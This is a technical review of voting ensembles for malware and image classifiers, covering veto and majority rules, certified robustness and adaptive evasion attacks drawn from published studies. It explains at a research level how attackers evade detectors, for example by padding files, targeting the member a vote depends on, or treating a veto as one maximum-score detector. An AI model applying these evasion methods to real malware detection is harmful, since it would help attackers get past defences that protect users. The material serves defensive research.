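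Stevens and Lowd (2013), in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, studied how hard such an evasion is to find when features take discrete values, such as whether a word appears in an email. They proved that an attacker can need exponentially many queries in the worst case against a union or intersection of linear classifiers. But if the classifiers share no features, known attacks on single linear classifiers still work efficiently.

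A constructed example shows how a veto can hide an evasion. Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no features, the attacker would like to keep all 40, and a file with none of them passes. The defender secretly chooses 20 of the features and arranges them in a circle. One member flags any file with a feature outside the secret set. Each of the other 20 members flags any file that has a particular secret feature but lacks the next one in the circle. All 21 members are linear, and only two combinations pass: no features at all, or exactly the secret 20. Every other query returns the same alarm, so the attacker learns only that one guess was wrong. There are about 138 billion possible secret sets.

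That ensemble would also flag almost every harmless file, so it isn't a practical detector. Exponential worst cases show only that no search method is fast against every veto ensemble, not that a usable one is hard to evade.

If the members of a veto ensemble use disjoint features, an attacker can test each member separately. Suppose the ensemble has three members, A, B and C, and the attacker knows which features each one uses and has a harmless file that passes the veto. The attacker replaces only the features that A uses with the values from the malicious file. B and C still receive harmless values and do not flag the file, so the ensemble's verdict matches A's. The attacker can find an easy way past A, do the same for B and C, and then combine the three solutions. The solutions cannot interfere with one another, because each member uses only its own features.

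The same trick works on a majority vote of three classifiers. If the attacker gives B harmless values and gives C malicious values that C flags, their votes split and A decides the outcome.

An edit to a real program tends to change several features at once, as Pierazzi and colleagues found, so two members with separate feature lists may still react to the same edit. This makes it harder for an attacker to fool the members one at a time, but it also means that one edit may fool both members despite their separate lists.

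Separate features don't guarantee different verdicts either. Vorobeychik and Li split the features of the Enron email collection into two non-overlapping sets, trained a spam classifier on each and chose between them at random for each message. The random choice made the system harder to copy when the classifiers had little training data. With more data the advantage faded, probably because both classifiers were accurate and so agreed on most messages. Their system didn't use voting, but a vote also gains little from members that agree.

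### When a vote guarantees detection

The vote count can also give a defender a guarantee. Suppose that an attacker can change at most c votes, whatever they know and however long they search. If m members flag the original file, at least m − c still flag the altered one. Detection therefore survives whenever

m − c ≥ k.

In other words, the share of malware that a k-of-n rule is sure to catch after c changed votes equals the share that a (k + c)-of-n rule catches when nobody is attacking. For harmless files the rule shifts the other way, and the attacker can trigger an alarm on any file that already has k − c alarms. Applied to the three independent detectors of the previous section, which detected 90%, 85% and 95% of malware, an attacker who can change any one vote has this effect:

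| Rule | Malware caught, no attack | Malware surely caught, one vote changed | Harmless files flagged, no attack | Harmless files that one changed vote could get flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 99.9% | 97.4% | 3.58% | 100% |
| Majority | 97.4% | 72.7% | 0.018% | 3.58% |
| Unanimity | 72.7% | 0% | Under 0.0001% | 0.018% |

The veto keeps nearly all its detections, while the majority vote loses a quarter of its own. A majority of three still detects a file after one member's vote is changed only if all three members originally flagged it.

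Justifying c is the hard part, because every member of an ordinary ensemble examines the whole file, so a single edit could change all the votes. A guarantee needs a design in which each vote depends on only part of the input. Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. A system's certified accuracy is the share of test files that it classifies correctly and provably would still classify correctly after any edit the certificate covers.

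Malware researchers borrowed a voting defence from image recognition. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) considered an attacker who can repaint one small square of a picture. They classified many partial views of the picture and took a vote. The damaged pixels lie together, so they appear in only some of the views. There are few enough views to classify them all, so the system can count the votes exactly instead of estimating them from a random sample.

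### Voting over chunks of a file

In *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) redesigned this method for MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program. They wanted a guarantee without losing much accuracy. An earlier defence had constrained MalConv's weights so that harmless-looking additions could not lower a file's score, but Saha and colleagues reported that its accuracy was only 88.36% and that some attacks still evaded it.

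In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) developed a similar design and worked out guarantees for both overwritten and inserted bytes. They trained a network to judge a program from a single chunk of consecutive bytes. To classify a new program, they cut it into non-overlapping chunks, ran the same network on each and took a majority vote, counting a tie as malware.

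If each chunk has z bytes, overwriting p consecutive bytes can affect at most

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra 1 is there because the overwritten stretch may start in the middle of a chunk. In the worst case, the attacker turns Δ malicious votes into harmless ones. The file stays flagged if malicious votes outnumber harmless votes by at least 2Δ, which is the condition m − c ≥ k with c = Δ and k equal to half the number of chunks.

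Bytes inserted in the middle of a program shift everything after them, which changes the contents of every later chunk. Gibert and colleagues therefore padded each section of the program with zeros until its length was a multiple of z. Content inserted between sections then fills its own chunks and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The attacker can add votes for "harmless" but cannot remove votes for "malicious", so a lead of Δ votes is enough.

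A program of 100,000 bytes split into 512-byte chunks gives 196 chunks, ignoring the padding. If 150 are classified as malicious and 46 as harmless, the malicious vote leads by 104. Detection survives any overwriting of up to 26,112 consecutive bytes and any single insertion of up to 52,736 bytes, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

Gibert and colleagues tested the method on about 77,000 Windows programs of up to one megabyte, roughly half of them malicious, with the newest programs reserved for the test. They used three network designs and four chunk sizes. One of the best combinations, a network called MalConvGCT with chunks of 1,024 bytes, classified 96.5% of unaltered test files correctly, compared with 96.7% for the same network without the vote. Its certified accuracy was:

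| Size of the change, as a share of the file | Overwritten bytes | Inserted bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 89.2% | 94.5% |
| 30% | 80.9% | 92.9% |
| 40% | 65.8% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 0% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 0% | 69.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The guarantee fails when the attacker can overwrite half the file or insert as many bytes as it already contains, since either is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. Small files are the most vulnerable because they have few voters. A 10,000-byte program yields only three chunks of 4,096 bytes, and overwriting a short stretch that straddles two of them can decide the result.

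The vote reduced accuracy more in other combinations. With a network called AvastConv, accuracy on the test files fell from 98.7% to between 95.1% and 96.2%. On a separate validation set it fell from 98.4% to about 87%, so the true loss could be much larger than the test figures suggest. Accuracy on a balanced set is also compatible with a false-positive rate of several per cent, which would be too high for use at a realistic base rate.

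The vote also held up against real attacks. The researchers took 500 malicious programs and used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate changes and keeps the best. It could see the defended system's scores, although it ran for only 50 rounds with ten candidates. Four of their tests on MalConv, with 512-byte chunks for the vote, gave these detection rates:

| Attack | MalConv alone | Vote over chunks | Certified for the vote |
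|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 96.8% | |
| 4,096 bytes inserted before the first section | 35.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Ten sections copied from harmless programs | 26.2% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Content inserted in gaps between sections | 22.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Several methods combined | 33.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

The figures in the certified column would hold even if the attacker searched much more effectively within the same limits. But how much the vote helps depends on the network. MalConvGCT detected 81.0% of the files under the combined attack without a vote, and the vote raised that only to 83.0%.

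### Voting over randomly shortened copies

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) classifies a file by running MalConv on altered copies of it and taking a vote. It makes on the order of a thousand copies, deleting each byte of each copy with probability q. Its certificate covers any mixture of up to r inserted, deleted and replaced bytes anywhere in the file.

The argument again limits how many votes can change. Suppose that the attacker replaces r bytes. A copy from which the random deletions have removed all r of them contains no trace of the attack, and this happens with probability qʳ. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − qʳ of the votes. If a share μ of the copies of the original file vote malicious, a majority of them still detects the altered file when

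μ − (1 − qʳ) ≥ ½.

This is the same condition as m − c ≥ k, with vote shares instead of counts. Proving that it also covers insertions and deletions takes more work because they change the file's length.

With this method, MalConv reached a certified accuracy of 91% against 128 edited bytes, but the system has to delete almost all of the bytes in each copy to achieve that. Under the formula, q¹²⁸ must be at least one half even if every copy votes malicious, so q must be at least 99.46%. Each copy of a 100,000-byte program then keeps about 540 bytes on average.

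The guarantee is probabilistic, because nobody can run the network on every possible shortened copy. Huang and colleagues estimate the vote from a sample, state the result at a chosen level of confidence and let the system abstain when the vote is too close. They also let the defender move the threshold in favour of the "malicious" verdict. This is the same choice as lowering k, and it extends the guarantee for malware but makes false alarms more likely.

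Gibert and colleagues objected that 128 bytes is far too few, since attackers commonly insert thousands. In their tests, the random-deletion version of MalConv detected 66.0% of the files under the combined attack, and the vote over chunks detected 85.2%. But they reported a deletion probability of 3%, and at that setting the formula above does not guarantee detection even if the attacker replaces just one byte. Their comparison therefore shows little about random deletion at the much higher rates needed for the 128-byte certificate.

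### Changes outside the guarantee

The two kinds of certificate are valid for different kinds of change. The vote over chunks tolerates a large change in one place but can fail against tiny changes in many places. In the 100,000-byte example, it tolerates 26,112 consecutive overwritten bytes. Yet changing 53 bytes, one in each of 53 chunks classified as malicious, could in the worst case turn a vote of 150 to 46 into one of 97 to 99. Random deletion covers scattered changes of that size but fails against a large insertion.

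Instruction swaps like those Salman and colleagues used can alter small pieces of code throughout a program, so they may fall outside the guarantee of a vote over chunks. They can also exceed 128 bytes. Huang and colleagues partly address this by counting edits to whole machine instructions instead of single bytes, so that a replaced instruction counts once however many of its bytes change.

Neither guarantee covers other kinds of changes. Compressing or encrypting a program so that it unpacks itself when it runs changes nearly every byte, and recompiling the source code with different settings can change almost as many. The guarantees also don't cover malware written from scratch, because there is no original file to certify, or files that the system missed before any change.

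*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies the same approach to features. It arranges a program's features into groups, removes some and adds noise to others before classifying the program. A certificate for features does not require counting bytes, but it covers only attacks that change the feature values by a limited amount. The defender still has to show that realistic edits stay within that limit.

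Padding a program is the simplest way to evade a vote over its chunks. Gibert and colleagues found that detection dropped sharply once they inserted harmless content as large as the original program. Earlier detectors had failed after a few hundred added bytes, so the vote forces the attacker to add far more. But doubling the size of a 100-kilobyte program is seldom a serious obstacle.

Padding works because the number of alarms that a majority requires grows with the file. If the rule required a fixed number of alarms, k, the extra chunks would make no difference, and a veto over chunks would catch any file with at least one malicious vote left. But a fixed threshold would also cause false alarms on long harmless files. If each harmless chunk had a 1% chance of an alarm, independently of the others, a veto would flag 86% of harmless files with 196 chunks. Requiring ten alarms would clear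 almost all of those files but still flag nearly every harmless one-megabyte program, which has about 2,000 chunks.

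## What happens when the attack is aimed at one member?

Salman and colleagues measured how often attacks transfer between three very different malware detectors. They altered files to fool each detector in turn, then applied all three voting rules to the results. They recommend a majority vote, but by their own counts the veto caught more malware, and most of its false alarms came from one bad member.

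### Three detectors and three attacks

The three members were MalConv, a random forest and ssdeep. MalConv reads a program's raw bytes. The random forest combines many decision trees and used measurements from EMBER, a standard set for Windows programs. Salman and colleagues kept only the measurements of the program's body, such as how often each byte value occurs and what text strings it contains. Ssdeep is a fuzzy hash. It cuts a file into pieces, computes a short code for each and compares the result with the codes of known files, so a program still resembles its original after a few pieces change.

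The attacker had full access to MalConv's internals but could see only the scores from the forest and ssdeep. In each attack, an existing tool made edits that preserve a program's behaviour until the program fooled the target or the tool ran out of options, time or attempts. The tool also altered harmless programs to try to make the target flag them. Of 3,362 malicious programs, the tool could process 82% when the target was MalConv, 56% when it was ssdeep and 34% when it was the forest. Salman and colleagues left the rest out of their results.

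This is how each attack changed the members' detection rates on the malicious files that it processed:

| Member attacked | Malicious files | MalConv | Forest | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 2,765 | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
| Forest | 1,148 | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| ssdeep | 1,889 | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

Each attack hurt its target much more than it hurt the other two members. The largest side effect was a ten-point drop for the forest in the attack on ssdeep, where the tool changed the files the most. These changes in totals may hide some transfer, because a member can miss files it used to catch while catching others it used to miss.

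Members that resemble each other would probably do worse. In the workshop version of the paper, Salman and colleagues claim poor transfer only between detectors that use different features, and cite earlier work in which attacks transferred between several kinds of model with the same features.

### What each voting rule caught

To compare the voting rules, Salman and colleagues used the 606 malicious and 101 harmless programs that the tool had processed in all three attacks. The ensemble's detection rates were:

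| Malicious files | Veto | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 94.39% | 54.13% |
| Altered to fool MalConv | 98.68% | 76.40% | 23.76% |
| Altered to fool the forest | 99.83% | 94.72% | 53.30% |
| Altered to fool ssdeep | 99.50% | 54.29% | 48.18% |

The veto missed 8, 1 and 3 files in the three attacks, while the majority vote missed 143, 32 and 277. If the ensemble used a majority vote, an attacker who could choose which member to fool would choose ssdeep, and nearly half of the altered malware would get through.

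The last row contains an error, however. It gives unanimity 292 detections, but ssdeep flagged only 63 of the files, and unanimity cannot catch more than its least sensitive member. The other rows agree with the members' own counts. If those counts are also right for the attack on ssdeep, unanimity caught at most 10.4% of the files, and the majority caught between 43% and 76%, a loss of at least 18 percentage points. If the members also erred independently, the majority would have caught about 55%, close to the published figure, and the veto about 93% instead of 99.5%. The majority's published loss of 40 points is therefore plausible.

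The attack on ssdeep did so much damage because the majority vote depended on ssdeep. It recognised every unchanged malicious file, so a majority needed only one more alarm, which MalConv or the forest supplied for 572 of the 606 files. Without ssdeep's vote, MalConv and the forest must both raise an alarm, and they had both done so for only 328 of the unchanged files (54.1%).

Salman and colleagues attribute the majority vote's poor result here mainly to the forest's high false-positive rate. That rate can't explain the missed malware, which depends only on how the members vote on malicious files.

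The attack on the forest was a much weaker test of voting, because it reduced the forest's detections only from 441 to 370. MalConv's detections rose from 459 to 541, perhaps because the edits made the programs look more like malware to MalConv. The majority vote detected slightly more malware after this attack than before, which is encouraging but mostly reflects the attack's weakness.

### A member that already knew the answers

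Ssdeep had a perfect record on unchanged files because Salman and colleagues filled its database with the hashes of the test files themselves, both malicious and harmless. It only had to look each file up. This is a reasonable way to test whether an altered file still resembles its original, but it doesn't measure how well ssdeep would detect malware that nobody has catalogued yet.

This setup made the majority vote look better than it would in practice. Because ssdeep was always right about unchanged files, the vote caught a malicious file if either of the other two members flagged it, but raised a false alarm on a harmless file only if both did.

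If the 606 malicious programs were instead new and ssdeep recognised none of them, the same counts give detection rates of 54.1% for the majority and 94.4% for the veto with no attack. Some new malware resembles older malware closely enough for a fuzzy hash to match, so the true figures would probably lie between these and the published ones.

### Where the false alarms came from

The veto's cost was severe. It flagged 40 of the 101 unchanged harmless files, while the majority flagged only one. The members' individual counts were 4 for MalConv, 37 for the forest and none for ssdeep, which is enough to work out who flagged what:

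| Flagged by | Harmless files |
|---|---|
| Forest only | 36 |
| MalConv only | 3 |
| Both | 1 |
| Neither | 61 |

The forest raised 37 false alarms, nearly all of the total, and the veto would have raised them too whatever the other members did. A veto of just MalConv and ssdeep would have raised four false alarms.

Removing the forest would also have weakened the defence, though. After the attack on ssdeep, MalConv flagged 462 malicious files and ssdeep 63, so together they could have caught at most 525, or 87%. The forest caught malware that the others missed. A stricter threshold for the forest might have kept some of that benefit with fewer false positives, but Salman and colleagues did not test one.

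The forest also flagged an unusually high share of the harmless programs used to test the voting rules, 36.6% of 101, compared with 11.6% of all 1,564 in the study. When the forest was the target, the attack tool could process only 212 of the harmless programs, and the forest had flagged nearly half of those before any alteration. Selecting files that the tool could process therefore made the veto look worse. On the full set, MalConv flagged 128 files and the forest 181, so the veto's false-positive rate must have been between 11.6% and 19.8%, which is still far too high for ordinary use.

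The majority's false-positive rate of one in 101 is very uncertain because it comes from so few files. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. At 5%, the majority would raise 50,000 false alarms per million harmless files.

Most of this difference doesn't show in the study's accuracy figures, because six out of every seven test files were malicious. The veto classified 94.3% of unchanged files correctly and the majority 95.1%. At a realistic base rate, with far fewer malicious files, the veto's false alarms would far outweigh its other errors.

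Salman and colleagues also report much higher false-positive rates after the attacks. The veto flagged 95% of the harmless files that the tool had altered to look malicious to MalConv and 96% of those altered to fool the forest. The majority flagged 63% and 21%. These rates matter if an attacker wants to get somebody else's software quarantined. An attacker who disguises malware leaves harmless programs unchanged, so the false alarms on them stay at 40 in 101 for the veto and 1 in 101 for the majority.

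Ssdeep's supposed false alarms are harder to interpret. The study recorded one for each of the 101 harmless files altered to fool it, apparently because it counted a harmless file as an error whenever the file no longer matched its own entry in the database. A real detector that looks for resemblance to known malware would more likely not have flagged them. The counts for the voting rules are inconsistent too, since the veto has only 47 false alarms on these files, fewer than ssdeep alone.

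The recommendation to use a majority vote is therefore based almost entirely on its lower rate of false alarms. Of the two rules, only the majority would be usable with these three detectors at these thresholds. But the experiment doesn't show that majority voting is the better defence against evasion, because the veto caught more malware in every attack. The gap was largest when the attacker fooled the member on which the majority depended most.

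### Does fooling more members leave more traces?

As a further argument for combining detectors, Salman and colleagues suggest that an attacker who has to fool several members must change the file more, which makes the alteration easier to recognise.

They tested this by training another model to distinguish original files from altered ones. It detected 99.8% of the files altered to fool MalConv and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the originals. For files altered to fool the forest, the figures were 99.3% and 2.2%. But for those altered to fool ssdeep, the model detected only 71.4% and wrongly flagged 29.8% of the originals. The files altered to fool ssdeep had been changed the most, so the comparison is evidence against the argument.

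The kind of edit seems to explain this. The tool moved code around to fool MalConv and the forest, but swapped individual instructions to fool ssdeep. Salman and colleagues suspect that moving code leaves filler instructions that look out of place, whereas swapped instructions blend in. When they compared only files altered to fool ssdeep, the amount of change did matter. Their model recognised all of the 20 most heavily altered files but only 11 of the 20 least altered, about what guessing would achieve.

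This makes the argument plausible but far from established. The model was trained and tested on output from the same tool, and another tool might leave different traces. The experiment also included no files that had fooled two or three members at once.

### Engines that the attacker did not target

Salman and colleagues also submitted the 707 test files and their altered versions to VirusTotal, where between 51 and 72 engines scanned each one. The attacks had not targeted these engines, so this was another test of transfer. After alteration, a larger share of engines flagged the harmless files, and a noticeably smaller share flagged the malicious ones. But that share fell below half for few of the malicious files, so a majority vote of the engines would still have caught most of them.

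Majority voting did much worse in an earlier experiment. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, describe how Gym-malware, one of the first programs to alter malware automatically, performed on VirusTotal. In one collection, 54 of 65 engines flagged the median file before alteration and only 26 afterwards. Random edits reduced the number to 16. A majority of 65 engines is 33, so a majority vote would have missed at least half of the altered files in both cases. A veto would have caught every file that at least one engine still flagged.

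Košťál and Jureček then built their own large collection of altered malware. They ran five programs similar to Gym-malware, in six configurations, on two sets of real malicious files. They measured success with a widely used detector from 2018, also named EMBER after the features it reads. If several programs produced altered versions of the same file, they generally kept the one with the lowest EMBER score, while trying to avoid large increases in file size.

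| | Files sorted by malware family | Files sorted by malware type |
|---|---|---|
| Original files that EMBER flagged | 18,750 | 25,204 |
| Of these, share that passed after alteration | 98.4% | 92.2% |

These are success rates for an attacker who can try several methods and keep the best result, so any one method would do worse. EMBER was also an easy target, because it had flagged only 42% of the family set before anyone altered the files.

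A newer detector, EMBER2024, flagged 97.6% of the same unaltered set. Košťál and Jureček found it much harder to evade, even when they aimed the attack programs directly at it. Replacing an outdated member can evidently help more than improving how its vote is counted.

They also trained new detectors with EMBER's design and features but different training data. These let through 26.1% of the files altered to fool EMBER in the family set and 72.9% in the type set. The lower rate probably overstates the detector's robustness, since the family set contains many similar programs and the detector trained on it did badly on other malware. The higher rate suggests that when an ensemble's members differ only in their training data, an attack aimed at one can also fool the others.

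Results were more mixed for commercial engines. Košťál and Jureček checked some of the files on VirusTotal, which then ran 70 engines, and looked separately at ten products rated highly by the testing institute AV-TEST. Most of those ten resisted the altered files well, but some other engines were very vulnerable. Attacks that had targeted EMBER were generally worse at evading commercial engines than those with other targets.

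An earlier test of AMG, one of the five programs, shows how large this effect can be. When trained to evade EMBER, AMG succeeded on 53.8% of files, but only 11.4% of attempts worked against MalConv. Against commercial engines, it succeeded an average of 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% for edits chosen at random. Training against one detector had made the attack worse at evading others, as happened with Gym-malware on VirusTotal. Edits can also make a file look more suspicious. EMBER flagged 3,001 files in the family set that it had passed before alteration, and nearly all of them had been altered by a program that targeted a different detector.

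This helps voting ensembles only if attackers optimise against the wrong detector. When another of the programs, MalwareTotal, targeted two commercial products directly, it evaded them with 92.6% and 98.5% of files in its developers' tests. The leading engines' resistance to files made for EMBER therefore doesn't show that they would withstand an attack aimed at them.

Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered files still worked. They warn that programs that alter files this way sometimes break them, so the evasion rates may be too high.

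### Malware that splits up its behaviour

Some attacks work against many detectors without targeting a specific one. For example, a program can divide its work among several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. A detector that monitors one thread then records only part of the program's behaviour. If the program also divides the work differently each time it runs, there is no fixed pattern to learn.

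Mauri and Damiani (2025), in *Hardening behavioral classifiers against polymorphic malware*, simulated this by distributing recorded system calls from real malware among threads. With only a few threads, the accuracy of some of the five standard models they tested fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing if half of the test cases were malicious.

Their defence combines training on malware of this kind with an ensemble whose voting scheme favours the "minority report", so a few alarms can outweigh a larger number of "harmless" verdicts. At best, it detected 99.7%. It also detected ordinary single-threaded malware better than a single model did.

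If a program spreads its malicious behaviour thinly, most of the evidence will look harmless, and a majority vote would discard the few alarms that may be the only useful signal. This is a good reason to favour the minority here. But Mauri and Damiani changed the training and the voting together, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the vote. The 99.7% figure also does not measure false alarms.

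### An attacker who knows every member

Security researchers sometimes cite a Microsoft study as evidence that a majority vote resists evasion. In *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Detection Models* (2018), Stokes, Wang and colleagues tested votes of three and five neural networks and found them more resistant than the other defences they tried. Their attacker was much stronger than the one in Salman and colleagues' experiment. The 2017 preprint, *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, assumes that the attacker has all the parameters and thresholds of every member.

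The networks classified programs by their behaviour when Microsoft's antivirus software ran them in an emulator, a simulated computer. Each program became a list of 50,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it made a particular system call. The data contained about 2.4 million distinct lists, 44% of them from malware.

The simulated attacker changed one feature at a time, up to 20 in all. Some versions of the attack used knowledge of the networks to choose the most influential features, and others chose features at random. The results appear only as charts. The highest success rate was almost 30% against a single undefended network, less than 12% against a majority vote of three, and less than 10% against a majority vote of five.

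Some of that improvement was possible without voting. The most vulnerable single network had only one hidden layer, meaning one layer of artificial neurons between its input and output. Single networks with three or four hidden layers also kept the attack's success rate below about 12%. Three voting networks therefore gave roughly as much protection as one deeper network, but took more computing power to train and run.

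All the members had the same basic design and read the same features, which usually makes it easier for an attack on one to transfer to the others, so a more varied ensemble might have done better. Stokes and colleagues tested only majority votes, so their results don't show whether a veto would have stopped more attacks. They were concerned about false alarms because these could lead to the removal of a critical part of the operating system. They wanted a false-positive rate of 0.01%, about 4,000 times lower than that of Salman and colleagues' veto.

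Stokes and colleagues also changed only the lists of features, not the programs themselves, and assumed that a malware author could rewrite the code to match. They considered it impossible to rewrite the programs themselves because there were more than two million files, most of them compressed or encrypted. The true success rates may therefore be lower. But the researchers chose the limit of 20 changes, and a patient attacker could make more.

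Stokes and colleagues found that their best defence, an ensemble, worked reasonably well when the attacker changed features at random, but they concluded that it only made evasion take longer when the attacker knew the networks.

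## Does a vote still help when the attacker targets the whole ensemble?

Research on images had already suggested that an ensemble does little more than slow down an attacker who knows every member. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three such combinations, knowing every component and the rule for combining them, and fooled all three with small changes to the images.

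They measured each change by its distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A program searched for the altered picture x′ that minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(x′), y),

where x is the original picture and y its correct label. The first term is the squared distortion. The second is a penalty J, computed from the classifier's scores F, that pushes the search towards a wrong answer, and c sets how heavily the penalty counts. If combining defences worked, this search should have failed more often or needed much more distortion.

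### Three combined defences

Feature squeezing runs one classifier on three versions of a picture: the original, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. Small malicious changes tend to lose their effect in the copies. The system flags the picture if the classifier's probabilities for any two versions differ by more than a threshold.

The ensemble of specialists recognises handwritten digits. One classifier handles all ten digits, and each of the others handles only some, such as those that attacks most often make a classifier confuse. If the general classifier and every specialist that covers a digit agree on it, the system averages only their outputs. Otherwise it averages the outputs of the whole ensemble, which usually lowers its confidence. The system can reject low-confidence pictures as attacks, so an attacker has to fool every relevant member.

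He and colleagues assembled the last defence themselves from three detectors of altered pictures that other researchers had designed separately. They combined them with a plain veto. The average distortion that the attacks needed was:

| Defence | Pictures | Before combining | After combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 3.86 (fewer colours only) | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small colour photographs | 0.945 (fewer colours only) | 0.601 |
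| Specialists | Digits | 3.65 (one classifier) | 3.87 |
| Veto of three detectors | Small colour photographs | 0.11 (no detector) | 0.18 |

The attack succeeded on every picture against feature squeezing and the specialists. He et al. give no success rate for the veto, but they constructed pictures that none of its detectors flagged. The veto increased the distortion by about 60%, but a person still could not see the change.

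Feature squeezing's apparent weakening on photographs when its parts are combined is probably due to a flaw in the measurement. A picture that passes the combined check should usually fool the reduced-colour copy too, so beating the whole system should rarely take a smaller change than beating that part alone. The search against that part alone most likely missed some smaller changes.

Feature squeezing had looked strong against attackers who ignored it. Its inventors reported that a simplified version was 98.8% accurate at telling altered digits from ordinary ones, and 87.5% accurate on photographs.

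### Attacking a veto as one detector

The method that defeated the three detectors works on any veto whose members' scores the attacker can compute. Since a veto is equivalent to taking the highest score, an attacker facing three detectors that raise an alarm above zero can treat them as a single detector with the score

D(x) = max(D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x))

and search for a picture that brings D below zero. Whichever member currently has the highest score determines the next change.

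He and colleagues suspected that this was easy because attacks transferred between the detectors, so they also attacked each one separately. These are the shares of the resulting pictures that fooled each detector, which go by the names of their first inventors:

| Made to fool | Fooled Gong | Fooled Metzen | Fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
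| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Attacking only one member can be a misleading test of the ensemble. On these figures, pictures made to fool the Feinman detector alone would get past the veto at most 18% of the time, because the Metzen detector catches the rest. A researcher who ran only that test could report that the veto stops at least 82% of attacks. But pictures made to fool Metzen alone would get past the veto between 43% and 51% of the time. An attacker who targets all three detectors together doesn't need an attack on one to transfer to the others.

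However, the three detectors were not very diverse. All guarded the same classifier, and two learned to recognise altered pictures in similar ways. He et al. concluded that combining weak defences does not automatically make a system more robust, which leaves open the possibility that a better combination would.

### Do many diverse members change the result?

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, argued that earlier ensembles had failed because they were too small. They built ensembles of up to 72 members for handwritten digits and 22 for colour photographs in 100 classes. Each member transforms the picture in its own way, for example by rotating, shifting, compressing or cleaning it, and then classifies the result. An attacker's change that survives one transformation may not survive the others.

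Meng and colleagues tested the design against black-box, gray-box and white-box attackers, and against one who knew the undefended classifier but not that a defence existed. Against this last attacker, the ensembles usually made fewer errors than two leading single-model defences. The black-box results were weaker. In one test, the researchers trained a substitute model on the system's answers and attacked that instead. With a medium-sized change, 72% of the altered pictures also fooled the undefended classifier, and 60% fooled a 12-member ensemble that averaged its members' probabilities.

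The white-box attacker faced a majority vote of 22 members. The attack targeted one member at a time and added each new change to the previous ones, until it had fooled enough members or reached a limit on the total change. Meng and colleagues expressed that limit as a fraction of the picture's own magnitude:

| Limit on the change | Pictures that fooled the vote | Members fooled, on average | Time per picture |
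|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4% | about 1 of 22 | under 2 seconds |
| 0.275 | 71.8% | 18 of 22 | 34 seconds |

The vote does make the attacker work harder. The stronger attack took about 170 times as long as attacking the undefended classifier, and its changes were large enough that a person would probably notice them. But half a minute of computing is not much for most attackers, and attacking even the 72-member ensemble took only about ten minutes per picture.

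A better attack might also need smaller changes to the input. To save time, Meng and colleagues built their attack from a method that takes a single step towards a wrong answer. An earlier paper by He and colleagues had warned that this method can fail where a repeated search succeeds.

Meng and colleagues also argued that a separate detector could catch such heavily altered pictures, and found that Feinman's detector recognised 89.8% of the digits altered this way. It was the weakest of the three detectors that He and colleagues had defeated, but this time the attack did not target it, so the 89.8% is another result against an attacker who ignores part of the defence.

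### A rule that resists extreme scores

A more recent image defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, uses a more elaborate combining rule. It reads a picture at several resolutions, adds noise and uses predictions from several layers of one network as the ensemble members.

Its rule first subtracts each member's highest score from all of that member's scores, so that no member can dominate by being extremely confident. It then subtracts the highest score any member gave each class from all of that class's scores. Finally, it takes the median score for each class, or the score at another fixed rank, and chooses the class with the highest result.

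Taking the median of the members' scores works much like a majority vote. With an odd number of members and a shared threshold, the median is above the threshold exactly when more than half of the scores are. Once an attacker has moved one member's score across the threshold, pushing it to an extreme therefore gains nothing more, although it could still shift an average.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the defence failed against attacks adapted to it. Standard attacks had failed because the defence's randomness and combining rule hid the information they use to guide their search. The adapted attacks cut its accuracy on altered pictures from 62% to below 15% on a dataset with ten classes, and from 48% to below 15% on one with 100 classes.

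Tests of voting rules are particularly prone to missing easy evasions. A hard vote changes only when some member crosses its threshold, so a small edit often leaves the verdict unchanged. An attack that relies on gradual feedback from the final verdict may stall even though an easy evasion exists. An attacker who knows the members can instead search using their individual scores and check the vote only at the end.

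### Choosing members at random

A defender can also try to make the system unpredictable by picking a member at random for each input. The detection rate is then the average of the members' detection rates, and the false-positive rate is the average of their false-positive rates. This avoids the veto's accumulation of false alarms but also gives up its extra detections. For three members that all flag the original file:

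| Members that the attacker fools | Random member | Majority | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes one time in three | Alarm | Alarm |
| 2 | Passes two times in three | Passes | Alarm |
| 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Choosing one member at random is better than a majority vote only when the attacker has fooled a majority of the members but not all of them. It never detects more than a veto does. It is also vulnerable to resubmission, since an attacker who has fooled just one of the three members has an 87% chance of getting the same file through within five attempts.

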